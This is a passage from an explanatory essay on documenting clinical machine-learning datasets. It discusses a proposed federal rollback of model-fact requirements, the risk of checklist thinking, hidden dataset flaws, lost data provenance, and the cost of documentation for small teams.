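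ONC's main aim was to reduce the burden on software developers. The law firm Reed Smith reports that the government also cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility when it proposed the change. The concern is reasonable, since a doctor who gets a sepsis alert at 4 am is unlikely to read 31 facts about the model. But the requirement had been in effect for less than a year when the government published the proposed rule, HHS's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2025), on 29 December 2025, so there had been little time to demonstrate its utility. The facts are also probably more useful to the people who choose or monitor a model than to a doctor at the bedside.

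### Paperwork, lost origins and small teams

A common worry is that people will fill in the forms and stop thinking. Adebamowo and colleagues warn that reviewers may mistake complete documentation for proof that the data are truthful. Alderman and colleagues hope for "culture change rather than checklists" and want developers to answer each item with a reflective statement instead of yes or no. Ciston (2025) goes further in the general guide *A Critical Field Guide for Working with Machine Learning Datasets*, writing that there is "no correct procedure, and no ideal dataset".

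Filling in a documentation form can make people look at data they had taken for granted, though no form can replace judgement about what a fact means for a particular decision. Rostamzadeh and colleagues cite researchers who completed a datasheet for BookCorpus, a collection of books that companies had used to train language models, and found several thousand duplicates. A hospital dataset with the same fault would include some patients twice, and a random split could put one copy of a patient's record in the training data and the other in the test data.

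Forms also depend on the honesty of the people who fill them in. One expert whom Rostamzadeh and colleagues interviewed could imagine someone with a peculiar dataset wanting to hide its oddities. Alderman and colleagues try to discourage this by asking people to treat documented limitations as a strength and missing information as a limitation. This will work only if buyers and journals judge datasets the same way. A hospital that chooses the model with the fewest listed faults may reward a developer for not looking carefully.

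It may also be too late to find out where old data came from. The compilers may have retired, and there may be no record of which ward used which blood pressure cuff. Rostamzadeh and colleagues point out that only a dataset's creators can say why they created it. When information is unavailable, Alderman and colleagues recommend saying so plainly.

Analysts can recover some of the history from the data themselves. If staff read blood pressure from a gauge marked every 2 mmHg and don't round, about a fifth of the readings should end in zero. If 60% do, some staff were rounding. The times of blood tests can show which ones doctors ordered at night, and a sudden jump in a diagnosis can point to a new payment rule. But a patient who stayed at home because she feared the bill leaves no such trace. To account for patients like her, a hospital needs outside data, such as a survey or a census, or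 a fresh test on its own patients. If it can get neither, it can restrict the model to decisions in which a mistake would do little harm.

A more serious objection is that documentation takes time and money, which Alderman and colleagues accept may be particularly hard for small teams and individual researchers to find. They want funders to pay for the work. The list may also be longer than necessary. In the online voting rounds, organisers would have removed an item only if at least 75% of participants voted against it, and no item reached that threshold. Alderman and colleagues acknowledge that tired participants may have accepted most items. The 26 people at the final meeting removed three items and added one.

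The people who document data are often not the ones who benefit, as with the nurses who would have to record cuff sizes for a distant modeller. One expert told Rostamzadeh and colleagues that universities give publications more weight than shared data when deciding on promotions. But documentation can also save its author time. Another expert reported getting about ten emails a day from people asking where to find things in a dataset. And if 50 teams use the same records, one careful description by the compilers takes far less work than 50 separate investigations by people who know less about the hospital.

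A team with an early model and no plans to use it on patients could reasonably report only the source of its data, how it made the labels and what it doesn't know. A fuller account becomes necessary when a hospital wants to act on the predictions, and by then a company or health service that can pay for it will usually be involved. The team still has to keep notes from the start, because a developer who didn't record why 3,000 patients were left out may not be able to explain the exclusion five years later.
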